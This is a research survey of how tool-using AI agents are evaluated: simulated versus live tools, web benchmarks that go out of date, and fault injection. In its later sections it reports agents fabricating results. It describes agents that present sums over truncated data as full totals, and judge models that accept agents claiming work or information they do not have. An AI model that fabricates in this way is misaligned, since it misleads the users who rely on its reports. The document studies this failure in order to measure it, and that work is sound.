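OccuBench attributes all three failures to the simulator, but the published traces leave the cause less clear. In the emergency room task, the instructions specified the vacated room, so the agent also made a mistake. In the support task, the agent asked for staff of tier 3 or above in the failed run, but tier 2 or above in the successful one. The specialist was tier 2, so a correct tool would also have left him out of the failed run's results. The order record in the third task included a 30-day return window, so a real shop might also have refused. With coded tools, a tester could settle these questions by running the same call and checking the reply.

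Pairwise agreement is also a lenient measure, because random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. By the scores in the table, the GPT-5.2 simulator kept 21 of the 28 pairs in the same order as Gemini, with six reversed and one tied. OccuBench describes one simulator as capable and another as poor, but their agreement counts differ by only three pairs.

Even perfect agreement between the simulators wouldn't show that either is accurate. Both models are given the same configuration and probably fill its gaps from similar training text, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose the real shop holds every refund above $40 until a manager approves it, but the documentation doesn't mention this. Both simulators would approve the $45 lamp refund immediately, and might then rank a quick agent above one that checks whether the money was sent, although the careful agent would do better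 in the real shop. OccuBench can't detect this error because it has no real environments for comparison. If the simulators rank two agents differently, however, at least one ranking must be wrong.

### Comparing the replies themselves

A more direct test sends the same call to the simulator and to the tool it imitates. Guo and colleagues did this for 70 APIs in StableToolBench and asked three people which reply looked more like a real one. The judges couldn't reliably tell them apart and picked the simulated reply more often. This doesn't show that the simulated replies were correct, because a fluent reply with the wrong order in it would also look real.

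*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compared the text of simulated and real replies using BLEU, a score that counts shared word sequences and reaches 100 for identical text. On successful calls to APIs that the group's own trained simulator had not seen, GPT-4o's replies scored only 13.4. Some of the difference is harmless, since two valid weather reports can share few words. On failed calls GPT-4o scored 10.7, which is more worrying because an agent needs the error message to decide what to do next.

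Guo and colleagues then trained a small model, MirrorAPI, on 95,272 pairs of requests and replies, most of them real. Its score rose to 89.9 on failed calls to unseen APIs, but only to 35.6 on successful ones. Error messages probably follow a few common patterns that a model can learn, but it can't learn the contents of an unfamiliar service's database from other services. They had also removed from the data replies that contradicted the documentation and most failures not caused by bad arguments, so the test gives little evidence of how well MirrorAPI imitates outages or undocumented behavior.

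Castellani and colleagues compared their simulator with the coded tools of ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. They gave both the same starting data and sent about eight calls to each of 20 tools, including calls that should fail. The simulator matched the coded tools on 151 of 161 replies, and 14 tools matched on every call. Most mismatches arose because the simulator and the coded tools checked for errors in different orders. If a call has both a bad password and a bad argument, for example, the coded tool may report one problem and the simulator the other. The simulator checks each call before it writes a reply, which may help it match the coded tools. Ordinary code first checks the tool's name and the types of its arguments, and then a language model checks subtler constraints and writes the reply.

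This result applies to tools that are fairly easy to imitate. For their own collection, Castellani and colleagues generated 85,447 synthetic tools, tested how reliably the simulator could handle them, and discarded about 14%. Discarding tools is sensible when producing training data, but a company still needs its refund system even if a language model imitates it badly.

In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared simulators with a real product, the workplace app Lark. They took 50 real interactions, half successful and half failed, and restored the data that had existed before each one, so a simulator couldn't fail just because a user or calendar was missing. They then checked whether it accepted the calls Lark had accepted and rejected the ones Lark had rejected.

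| Simulator | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls rejected | Overall accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 12 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 58% | 53.3% |
| Documentation and recorded behavior | 23 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 94% | 93.8% |

F1 combines the share of accepted calls that were valid with the share of valid calls that were accepted. The simulator built from documentation alone did little better than random guessing. It rejected more than half of the valid calls, often because it enforced constraints that Lark doesn't have. An agent tested on this simulator would have looked worse than it was, and a developer might have tried to fix calls that already worked.

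The better simulator came from recordings of the live tools. Annotators wrote calls that worked, and a language model altered them to produce failures, for instance by leaving out a required field or combining contradictory arguments. Wang and colleagues ran all these calls on the real servers and had a language model write Python code that reproduced the replies. The finished tool is therefore a scripted environment, and it keeps its state in a file. Fifty interactions are too few to measure accuracy precisely, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

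Castellani and colleagues reached 94% agreement on ACEBench without recorded behavior, but the documentation-only simulator for Lark reached 58%. The two tests differ in several ways, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. One likely cause is that ACEBench's tools behave roughly as described, while Lark enforces rules that its documentation omits. If so, a simulator's agreement with a coded benchmark is weak evidence that it would match a commercial service.

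### A correct reply with the wrong state behind it

A simulator can return the right reply to a `refund_item` call and still get the changes to the stored data wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 400 tool calls from 167 coded environments. Seven language models were each given the full current state, the call and the tool's source code. They had to predict the reply and every change to the stored data, and both had to match the real execution exactly.

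The models predicted the state correctly in at least 97% of cases when a call changed nothing, but in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% across models for calls that made one change, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that made exactly five. Liu and colleagues call this drop the "state-change cliff". Some models did better again at seven changes, because many of those calls repeated one simple update across several records.

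A single refund could easily change five fields, such as the item's status, the order total, the customer's balance, the payment log and the time of the last update. The models often predicted the reply correctly but missed such side effects. When they got the state wrong on calls with three or more changes, GLM-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 still gave exactly the right reply 50–64% of the time. The agent would see nothing unusual unless it later read one of the affected fields.

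These figures overstate how often a simulator would mislead an agent. One wrong timestamp counts as a complete failure, and a model can't predict a timestamp that the code takes from the clock. The models' extended reasoning was also off in the main tests, and some groups with many changes had only four to six samples. But the models were given the exact state and the source code, while a simulator like OccuBench's has to reconstruct the state from the conversation and usually works without code, which should make the task harder.

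A 4-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained for this purpose did only slightly better than the best general model, predicting the state correctly in 45.3% of all 400 cases compared with 42.3%. It did better when calls made up to four changes, but its accuracy was also close to zero when they made more. Running code is still a more dependable way to update a database than having a model predict the result.

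### What each check can detect

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) grades simulated replies against real ones with a rubric that separately covers format, the correctness of verifiable facts, consistency with the earlier state, and completeness. The rubric allows reasonable variation in real-time numbers. Most of the other checks cover only some of these properties.

| Check | Compared with | Format | Success or failure of the call | Content | Consistency over many calls |
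|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StableToolBench*, human judges | Real services | Yes | Not separately | Relevance only | No |
| *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* | Real services | Through text similarity | Failed calls scored separately | Through text similarity | No |
| Castellani and colleagues | Coded tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Lark | Through text similarity | Yes | Through text similarity | Not separately |
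| *EnvSimBench* | Coded tools | Exact match | Yes | Exact match | No, but it checks the state that later replies depend on |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Real tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Consistency over many calls matters because small error rates add up. OccuBench's tasks average about 16 tool calls. If each simulated reply had a 94% chance of matching the real one, independently of the others, only about 37% of 16-call runs would contain no mismatch. Many mismatches would be harmless, such as an error message with different wording. But in a simulator without a database, a wrong reply becomes part of the context for every later reply, so errors are unlikely to be independent.

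*Gecko* (2026) measured how much simulated tool replies affect a language-model judge's verdicts on multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. The judge recognized 96.7% of successful runs when replies came from the benchmark's own tools and 91.3% when they were simulated. It caught 87.5% of failed runs in both conditions. However, BFCL's own tools are code rather than live services, so this comparison leaves out the outages and undocumented rules of a live service.

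## Live tools and what they do to a measurement

A simulator can reproduce only what its documentation, recordings or training data contain, so some testers connect agents to real services instead. *MCP-Atlas*, from Scale AI, argues that a model can reason and converse well but still fail at using tools from start to finish, and that tests with simulated APIs or small tool sets don't measure this.

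### The case for real servers

*MCP-Atlas* tries to correct three weaknesses of earlier benchmarks. Mocked servers leave out errors that real ones produce. Checks that compare an agent's calls with a reference solution penalize other valid solutions. And if a tester supplies only the relevant tools, the agent never has to find them.

Of these problems, only the overly well-behaved servers require real tools to fix. An end-state check already accepts any valid sequence of calls, and a tester can add irrelevant tools to a scripted environment. The case for using real servers therefore rests on what they return: rate limits, temporary errors, results split across pages, and mismatches between versions of a data format. For example, a real shop's order search might return 20 orders at a time, and an agent that reads only the first page would tell a customer that an older order doesn't exist.

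The benchmark has 1,000 requests, none of which names a tool, and 36 servers that offer 220 tools. In one task, a user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper on ad controls, plus the date and locality of "our" most engaging ad campaign from 2015 to 2023. The agent has 12 tools and needs three of them, one to search a repository of papers and two to find and query a database in Notion, a workspace app. The answer key lists five factual claims, three of them about a three-way tie for the highest engagement. A judge model scores each claim 1, 0.5 or 0, and the run passes if the average is at least 0.75. An agent that reports only one of the tied campaigns can get at most half credit on those three claims, so its average is at most 0.70 and it fails, even though the user asked for a single date.

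The judge is given only the final answer, so an agent can reach a correct answer by any route and still pass. But a lucky guess also passes, and an unintended write along the way doesn't affect the score. This scoring therefore suits questions better than actions such as refunds.

In May 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored highest of the 20 models tested, at 82.2%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 79.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 78.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last at 40.2%. The order at the top depends partly on the judge: Opus 4.7 ranked second with the main judge but third and fifth with two others. The results predate models such as GPT-6 Astra, which Scale Labs lists on other leaderboards.

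A language model also sorted about 6,900 failed runs by their main cause. It attributed 36.7% to tool calls and 63.3% to what *MCP-Atlas* calls cognitive failures, such as stopping too early (18.7%), misunderstanding the task (15.1%) or combining the results wrongly (12.0%). The tool-call failures break down as follows:

| Tool-call failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| No tool call at all | 10.5% |
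| Poor recovery from a tool error | 10.3% |
| Wrong tool | 9.0% |
| Malformed arguments | 6.9% |

Poor recovery, which accounts for 10.3% of failures, is the only type of failure that directly involves a tool returning an error. A scripted environment could have exposed most of the others. For instance, OpenAI's o3 Pro made no tool call in 40.1% of its failed runs, which can be detected without a live service. The 10.3% may understate how many failures real servers cause, because an agent might also stop early after reaching a rate limit. Still, this diagnosis supports live testing less than one would expect from the arguments for it.

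### What the testers still control

Much of *MCP-Atlas* isn't live. The testers pin each server's version, make most of its file system read-only, and let it connect only to the services it needs. Those services can still change or fail, but some servers, such as the calculator and the local file server, hardly depend on any. The Notion database in the example runs on real software but presumably holds data the testers entered. Task writers also had to choose information that would stay valid throughout the evaluation. They spent an average of 4.6 hours on each task, or about 4,600 hours for the full set.

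Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, made live testing easier to repeat by leaving out every server that needs an access key. They narrowed 5,588 server listings to 70 servers with 527 tools, which anyone can run as a single package. This limits coverage, since actions such as issuing a shop's refunds require authorization. The 95 tasks mostly concern everyday needs such as news, prices and spreadsheets. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of them, while most of the 12 models completed 30% to 50%. Nearly half of the failures that Mo and colleagues analyzed occurred because the search system didn't find a suitable tool. Network timeouts were counted in a small category of other failures.

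Even with fixed server versions, scores can change between editions of a benchmark. Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas* gives 62.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In the May 2026 edition, both scored about 70%, so Claude's eight-point lead had disappeared. Changes to the tasks, the judge, the agents' software or the outside services could each explain this, and a tester may be unable to tell which, because the services may no longer behave as they did.

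### A random draw of servers

Both benchmarks selected servers that work, whereas Afsar tested servers without that filter. The official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers in August 2026. He drew 400 at random from those that users install as JavaScript packages and run on their own computers, then launched each one once, without credentials or repairs.

| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
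| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed the handshake | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

The handshake is the opening exchange that establishes a connection between the agent's software and the server. In a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers, 16 (66.7%) completed it. Choosing well-known servers makes the ecosystem look more reliable than it is.

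The 37.5% isn't an estimate of how often a deployed agent's tools fail, because the draw gives an abandoned hobby project the same weight as a server with thousands of users, and a company would notice that a server doesn't start before giving it to an agent. Some servers might also have started on a second attempt. The draw excluded internet-hosted servers, which can disappear quickly. Afsar cites an audit in which 41.6% of confirmed servers vanished within three days.

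The servers that did start offered 2,766 tools, and none had a fatal schema violation, meaning that every tool described its arguments in a valid format. An agent's software is therefore unlikely to encounter a description it can't read, although a correctly formatted description can still be wrong. However, 58.8% of the tools lacked the optional labels that an agent can check before calling a tool to see whether it only reads data or can also delete it.

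Afsar then compared these tools with those in the function-calling benchmark BFCL and the tool-use benchmark UltraTool. After removing exact copies, he counted a tool as a near-duplicate if the wording of its name and description closely matched another tool's. Near-duplicates made up 2.8% of the real tools, 16.7% of BFCL's and 0.3% of UltraTool's, so the synthetic descriptions weren't consistently more or less repetitive than real ones.

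Real servers and BFCL also differ in where near-duplicates occur. Among the real tools, near-duplicates always belonged to the same server, typically as families of tools that list, get and create the same kind of item, so an agent connected to that server sees them together and has to choose between them. In BFCL, nearly all of them belong to different tasks, so they make the tasks less varied without making the choice of tool much harder.

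### Luck and judges

Suppose each call to a live service has a 2% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the agent. A run of ten calls has no such failures with probability 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, so about 18% of such runs have at least one.

Suppose two identical agents would each solve the same 70 of 100 tasks if no calls failed, and that one failed call ruins a run. Both would average about 57 solved tasks. But the failures would hit different runs, so in about a third of such comparisons the two scores would differ by five points or more, which a developer could easily mistake for progress.

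The calculation treats failures as independent, but real outages come in clusters. If a weather service goes down for an hour, every weather task in that hour fails, and an agent tested the next day has an advantage. Running both agents on each task at about the same time reduces this problem, but an agent that makes more calls is still at a disadvantage. At the same 2% failure rate per call, 10% of five-call runs encounter a failure, compared with 33% of twenty-call runs, so an agent that makes extra calls to double-check its work is more likely to encounter one.

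Testers can also repeat runs spoiled by an outage. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), a revised test for agents that use websites, allows a retry after an outage, a rate limit or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors), but not after an agent's own mistake. This makes comparisons fairer but loses some of the realism that justified live testing, because an agent that waits out a rate limit no longer has much advantage over one that gives up. To measure recovery, testers can schedule faults in a scripted environment instead of waiting for a live service to fail.

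Changing data also makes scoring harder. A fixed answer key would go out of date, so Mo and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judge each run against a list of key points. The judge agreed with human annotators about 80% of the time. In 45% of the disagreements, the agent acted as if it had finished the task or had information it lacked, and the judge accepted this. This error is worrying because it rewards agents for inventing data.

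When Mo and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V3 with another judge, all 12 models scored 1 to 13 points lower, but their ranking barely changed. Exact checks are still possible for some changing data. According to *MCP-Atlas*, an earlier benchmark called MCP-Universe checks answers against real-time data. But someone has to write those checks, and MCP-Universe has only 231 tasks.

### Websites and expiring tasks

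Browser agents have been tested in both recorded and live environments for longer than any other kind of agent. Mind2Web, a benchmark from 2023, used saved copies of pages from 137 sites. *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) reports that Mind2Web counts any departure from the recorded steps as a failure, even if the agent finds another valid route. Testing on live sites avoids that problem, but the tasks can expire.

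*WebCanvas* (2024) moved a sample of 780 Mind2Web tasks to the live web. Of these, 96 (12%) had expired within about a year. The researchers dropped another 142 that were ambiguous or for which they couldn't define clear checkpoints, which left 542. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of the original Mind2Web tasks were out of date within two years.

WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, has gone out of date because nobody maintains it. Akkil and colleagues found more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, many of them now in the past. An agent might be asked to book a hotel for January 2024, for example. Developers repaired the set in different ways. One removed 55 tasks as impossible, though many were only difficult, while others removed eight or three. One changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much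 easier to find. Some counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and others didn't report how they handled it. Location also matters, because a site may show different pages in India and the United States.

These choices can affect scores as much as a better agent would. *Back to Basics* (2026) moved the dates in 64 tasks forward by three years and removed 107 tasks that were outdated or impossible to complete from the researchers' network. The same agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the remaining 536. The judge had accepted the agent's answers on 17 of the removed tasks, so either some of those tasks were still possible or the judge was wrong.

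Testing can also change how a live site behaves. On Online-Mind2Web, a live successor to Mind2Web, researchers waited two minutes between visits to a site because bot checks became more frequent as requests increased. A tester who sends many requests from one address may therefore make the site harder for the next agent, and also risks accidentally harming outside systems.

### Harder tasks, stricter judges or real tools

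Xue, Qi and colleagues (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025) tested agents on Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks, which cover 136 live websites, and had people judge the results. Success rates were far below those developers had reported on WebVoyager, and many recent agents didn't outperform SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Yuan and colleagues note that Browser Use fell from about 90% on WebVoyager to 30% on Online-Mind2Web.

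Using real websites does not by itself explain such drops, because WebVoyager also runs on them. The table compares what changed in four cases, including a controlled experiment in *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026).

| Comparison | Scores | Websites | Tasks | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use on WebVoyager and on Online-Mind2Web | About 90% and 30% | Live in both | Different, on 136 sites instead of 15 | Automatic with partial human review, then human |
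| Operator on WebVoyager and on the version by Akkil and colleagues | 87% and 68.6% | Live in both | Partly replaced and reworded | Unknown, then human |
| One agent in *Back to Basics*, before and after removals | 60.3% and 69.2% | Live in both | Outdated and blocked tasks removed | Same |
| One model tested by Ishmam and Marino, on its best and worst site versions | 21.4% and 2.6% | Scripted in both | Same | Same |

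None of these rows compares synthetic with real tools. For Browser Use, both the tasks and the judging changed, so the 60-point drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

Part of the original 90% may come from the review procedure. Browser Use's developers had people check the runs that an automatic judge had failed or couldn't decide, but not the ones it had passed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, and the judge is wrong about 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures. The judge then wrongly fails 12 runs and wrongly passes 8. If reviewers check only the failed runs, they correct the 12 but miss the 8, and the agent is credited with 68 successes. Akkil and colleagues cite disagreement of 20% to 40% between automatic judges and people on WebVoyager, so an error of this size is realistic.

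In their own test, OpenAI's web agent, Operator, succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported. They had replaced the tasks that needed little or no browsing, about 15% of the original set. If Operator had passed all of those, removing them would lower its reported score only to about 85%. About 10% of the revised tasks require deeper reasoning, more navigation or time-sensitive content. Even if Operator had failed all of these too, it would still have scored roughly 76%.

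That leaves about eight points to be explained by other changes, such as clearer success criteria, a rule that the agent must finish on the named website, and changes to the sites or to Operator. The estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed an unknown number of tasks before its test. Akkil and several of his coauthors also work for Emergence AI, which has built a competing web agent. But not all of their rules were harsh, since they let people help with CAPTCHAs.

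Low scores on live sites also change over time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) measured 42.3% on Online-Mind2Web for SeeAct with GPT-5, and 40.0% for Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4. Browser Use had earlier scored 30%, and the improvement could come from a newer model, different judging or changes to the sites.

Yuan and colleagues argue that tests on controlled websites overstate how robust agents are, because these sites lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. This is plausible, but testing it requires changing the website without changing the tasks or the judging. Ishmam and Marino did this for one kind of change, site redesign. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modeled mostly on different eras of web design. The content, the 231 goals and the checks stayed the same across versions.

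When Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, worked from screenshots with labeled elements, its success rate ranged from 2.6% to 21.4% across the six versions. When it read the page as text, the rate varied by only 7 to 8 points. A redesign can therefore hurt an agent even if the task hasn't changed, at least if the agent is weak and relies on images. Agents that call tools through MCP receive structured data instead of a page layout, so the text results are the closer comparison. Even the variation with text is probably larger than a typical yearly update would cause, because the six versions span much of the web's history.

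## Injected errors, partial results and silently wrong data

Fault injection means making a tool fail on purpose, at a chosen point and in a chosen way. Testers then don't have to wait for a live service to fail, and they can test every agent on the same failure. An explicit fault produces a timeout or an error code, while a silent fault produces a reply that looks valid but is incomplete, out of date or wrong.

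### How a tester injects a fault

The injector is a program between the agent and its tools. Designs differ, but most follow these steps:

1. The injector intercepts a tool call, such as `get_order("A17")`.
2. It picks a type of fault. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, use six explicit faults (timeouts, rate limits, server errors, authorization errors, garbled replies and changed data formats) and three silent ones (missing data, out-of-date values, and numbers that are off by 10% to 25%).
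3. It picks the moment. Chen and colleagues' injector draws at random before each call and leaves 60% of calls alone. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, triggers at most one fault per run. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, name a target call for each task, so that every agent meets the fault at the same point.
4. It picks a duration. A fault may clear after one call, clear on half of the retries, or last for the whole run.
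5. It returns the altered reply and keeps the underlying data consistent. For an explicit fault, Chen and colleagues' injector doesn't run the call, so nothing changes. For a silent fault, it runs the call normally and alters only the reply.
6. After the run, a check scores the agent's recovery from the final state, the final answer or the record of the run.

In the refund example, the two kinds of fault call for different skills:

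| | Timeout | Missing item |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to `get_order("A17")` | "Error: request timed out after 30s" | An order that contains only the kettle |
| What reveals the fault | The error message | The customer's mention of a lamp |
| Sensible response | Call `get_order` again | Call again, or look up the order another way |
| Possible mistakes | Giving up, or inventing the order's contents | Telling the customer that the order never included a lamp, or refunding the kettle |

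An agent can detect the missing item only because the customer mentioned the lamp. If the customer had asked for a refund on everything in the order, no agent could have known from this reply that an item was missing, so it would be unfair to count the miss as poor detection.

In step 5, when Chen and colleagues' injector returns a timeout for `refund_item`, the refund has never happened, so retrying is always safe. They acknowledge that they don't simulate requests that fail after partly taking effect. An agent that retries refunds without checking the order first could therefore wrongly pass the test. In a scripted shop, a tester can check for this by running the refund, returning a timeout anyway, and then counting the refunds in the final state.

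*OccuBench* can't guarantee step 5, because its simulator has no database. If the simulator leaves the lamp out of one reply as a temporary silent fault, it may treat the order as containing only the kettle from then on.

### Tasks that a fault makes impossible

The simplest injector rejects calls at random. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song et al., 2026) did this on a set of planning puzzles, with probabilities of 10% and 30%. The one model tested this way, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, scored lower as the rate rose. Such a test can reward an agent for repeating failed calls without working out why they failed. If each call fails independently with probability 30%, an agent that retries up to twice gets a given call through 97% of the time. Permanent faults, by contrast, can make a task impossible. If the only tool that can look up an order is down for the whole run, even a perfect agent fails the task,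 so the result doesn't measure how well it recovers.

Chen and colleagues therefore decide before each run which response is right:

- **Retry.** The injector adds random faults, but never more than two in a row on the same tool, so a third attempt always gets a normal reply.
- **Switch.** One of several equivalent tools is down for the whole run. For example, `get_order` always fails, but a tool that lists all of the customer's orders still works.
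- **Stop.** Every workable route is down, so the agent should tell the customer or hand over to a human.

The published scores cover only retrying and switching, because the checks in τ²-bench and BFCL give no credit for correctly giving up. Chen and colleagues use the third scenario, in which the agent should give up, only to train models. An agent could therefore do well in their tests and still keep calling a dead service in deployment.

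Scores fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of seven models and ten sets of tasks, by 1.8 to 46.7 percentage points. Qwen3-4B dropped the most, from 71.9% to 25.2% on a set of retail requests. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which rose six points on a set of airline tasks, but that is within the noise for a set of only 50 tasks.

Injecting faults also revealed differences between models that scored about the same without them. On the τ²-bench retail tasks without faults, Qwen3-4B scored 56.1% and the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 57.9%. With faults, they scored 15.8% and 42.1%. Based on the first scores alone, a company would have had little reason to pay for the larger model.

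### Telling a fault's effect from ordinary variation

An agent that fails after a timeout might have failed anyway. Kraishan measured how often this happens. He ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, with either no fault or one of four faults: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed argument, or a corrupted value. A run counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. He also compared fault-free runs with each other. He used a language model to judge whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem.

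| Condition | Same final state as a fault-free run | Treated the reply as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 91.6% |
| Renamed argument | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Corrupted value | 60.4% | 58.8% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 91.2% |

Two fault-free runs agree only 63.3% of the time, compared with 59.6% after timeouts, so the timeout accounts for less than four points of disagreement, and even that could be chance. Without the first row, a tester might conclude that timeouts ruin 40% of runs. Some of the disagreement may also be harmless, since two successful runs can leave slightly different records.

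The baseline also varies by model. Fault-free runs agreed 84.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning, but only 41.7% of the time for three other models. Using a single baseline run would have made the less consistent models seem much worse at recovery.

Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. Kraishan explains that no retry can restore a lost tool, so some of those tasks may have been impossible. Chen and colleagues' scenarios address this problem.

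Chen and colleagues estimate the run-to-run noise on their smallest task sets at 5 to 7 points, so several of the 69 declines may be due to chance, but the larger ones are not. On 402 retail tasks, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 64.3% to 20.1%, and the standard deviation across five repetitions of the faulted test was only 1.4 points.

### Why silent faults harm answers more than databases

*OccuBench* tested nine models with two faults per run, each affecting two consecutive calls. All the faults clear if the agent retries. On average, the models completed 67.5% of tasks without faults, 62.6% with explicit faults and 53.4% with silent ones. Every model did worse with silent faults than with explicit ones. *OccuBench*'s claim that silent faults are also harder than an even mix of the two is less convincing, because the average with mixed faults was only a point higher, at 54.4%, and five of the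 nine models did worse with the mix.

Kraishan's results suggest that silent faults are hard because agents often miss them. Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit fault, but only 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had succeeded, so the 58.8% figure overstates how reliably they detected corrupted values. Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, because an agent can't spot a wrong number if nothing else in the task contradicts it.

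Yet corrupted values had almost no effect on the final state in Kraishan's tests. Chen and colleagues found the opposite order from *OccuBench*, with Qwen3-4B passing 21% to 34% of runs with silent faults and 6% to 15% of runs with explicit ones.

One likely reason is that the tests score different things. In Chen and colleagues' tests, if `refund_item` times out and the agent doesn't try again, the refund doesn't happen and the end-state check fails. If the fault silently changes the confirmation from $45 to $36, the database still records the correct $45. The agent may tell the customer the wrong amount, but the run still passes unless the test also checks the message. *OccuBench* instead scores the record of the whole run against a rubric.

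RetryRealistic, a testbed by Kaynar and colleagues, has 30 tasks that use real files, databases and a local web server, with nine types of fault. Four agents completed 2,100 runs with faults. A judge compared each final answer with the ground truth and classified it as correct, fabricated (a wrong or unsupported answer presented as fact) or an honest failure. The table shows six of the nine faults.

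| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Authorization required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, the agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750. Success rates were far lower when agents were denied permission than when they received partial data, but most agents that lacked permission said so, and a user would know to get the answer elsewhere. A user given the $32,000 figure could put it in a financial report without knowing it was wrong.

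The 38.3% probably understates the danger of truncated data, because the partial-data fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it triggered, for instance when the reply had only one row.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of the reply causes fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues changed only the reply, keeping the affected call and the duration of the fault the same. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs after a partial reply, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after a message that the data was unavailable. The difference was small for the weakest agent, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37% of runs after a partial reply and 33% after a message that the data was unavailable.

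Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behavior silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data on first sight and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Retrying would rarely have helped, though, because these faults persisted. The agent needed to notice the fault and use a different source.

Simple instructions don't seem to help agents notice incomplete or wrong data. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to invent data, which reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. When tools returned partial data, however, the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. When Kraishan asked two models to check every tool result, detection didn't measurably change. An honesty instruction can help when an agent has detected that data is missing, but an agent that sums half a table treats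 the sum as the full total.

Automatic checks also tend to miss fabrication that follows partial data. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines a stronger language model with code that checks the answer against the tool outputs. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when tools returned partial data. A total computed from truncated rows matches the rows the agent received, so the code doesn't flag it.

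### Whether stronger models cope better

Stronger models generally complete more tasks under faults, mostly because they also complete more tasks without faults. It is less clear whether they lose a smaller share of their performance. The table gives *OccuBench*'s results. The last column shows how much of its clean score each model kept under silent faults.

| Model | No faults | Explicit faults | Silent faults | Share kept |
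|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 75.9% | 70.4% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 73.3% | 63.1% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 68.1% | 53.9% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 61.0% | 51.6% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 59.9% | 56.0% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 62.8% | 45.0% | 70% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 50.0% | 40.6% | 63% |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 59.4% | 52.6% | 84% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 52.9% | 47.1% | 87% |

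The two strongest models kept a large share of their fault-free scores when faults were silent, but so did the weakest. Seven of the 36 pairs of models changed order between the fault-free and silent-fault tests. Kimi K2.5 led MiniMax M2.7 by 10 points without faults and trailed it by 6.5 with silent ones. A ranking from a fault-free environment may therefore not hold where data is often incomplete. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.7 also swapped places when a different language model simulated the tools, so their reversal needs to be confirmed in an environment where the tools run as code.

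An agent's ability to recover from faults is also separate from its honesty when it fails. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave correct answers at similar rates (67.6% and 62.9%), but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often (19.0% of runs against 5.5%). Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data. The type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

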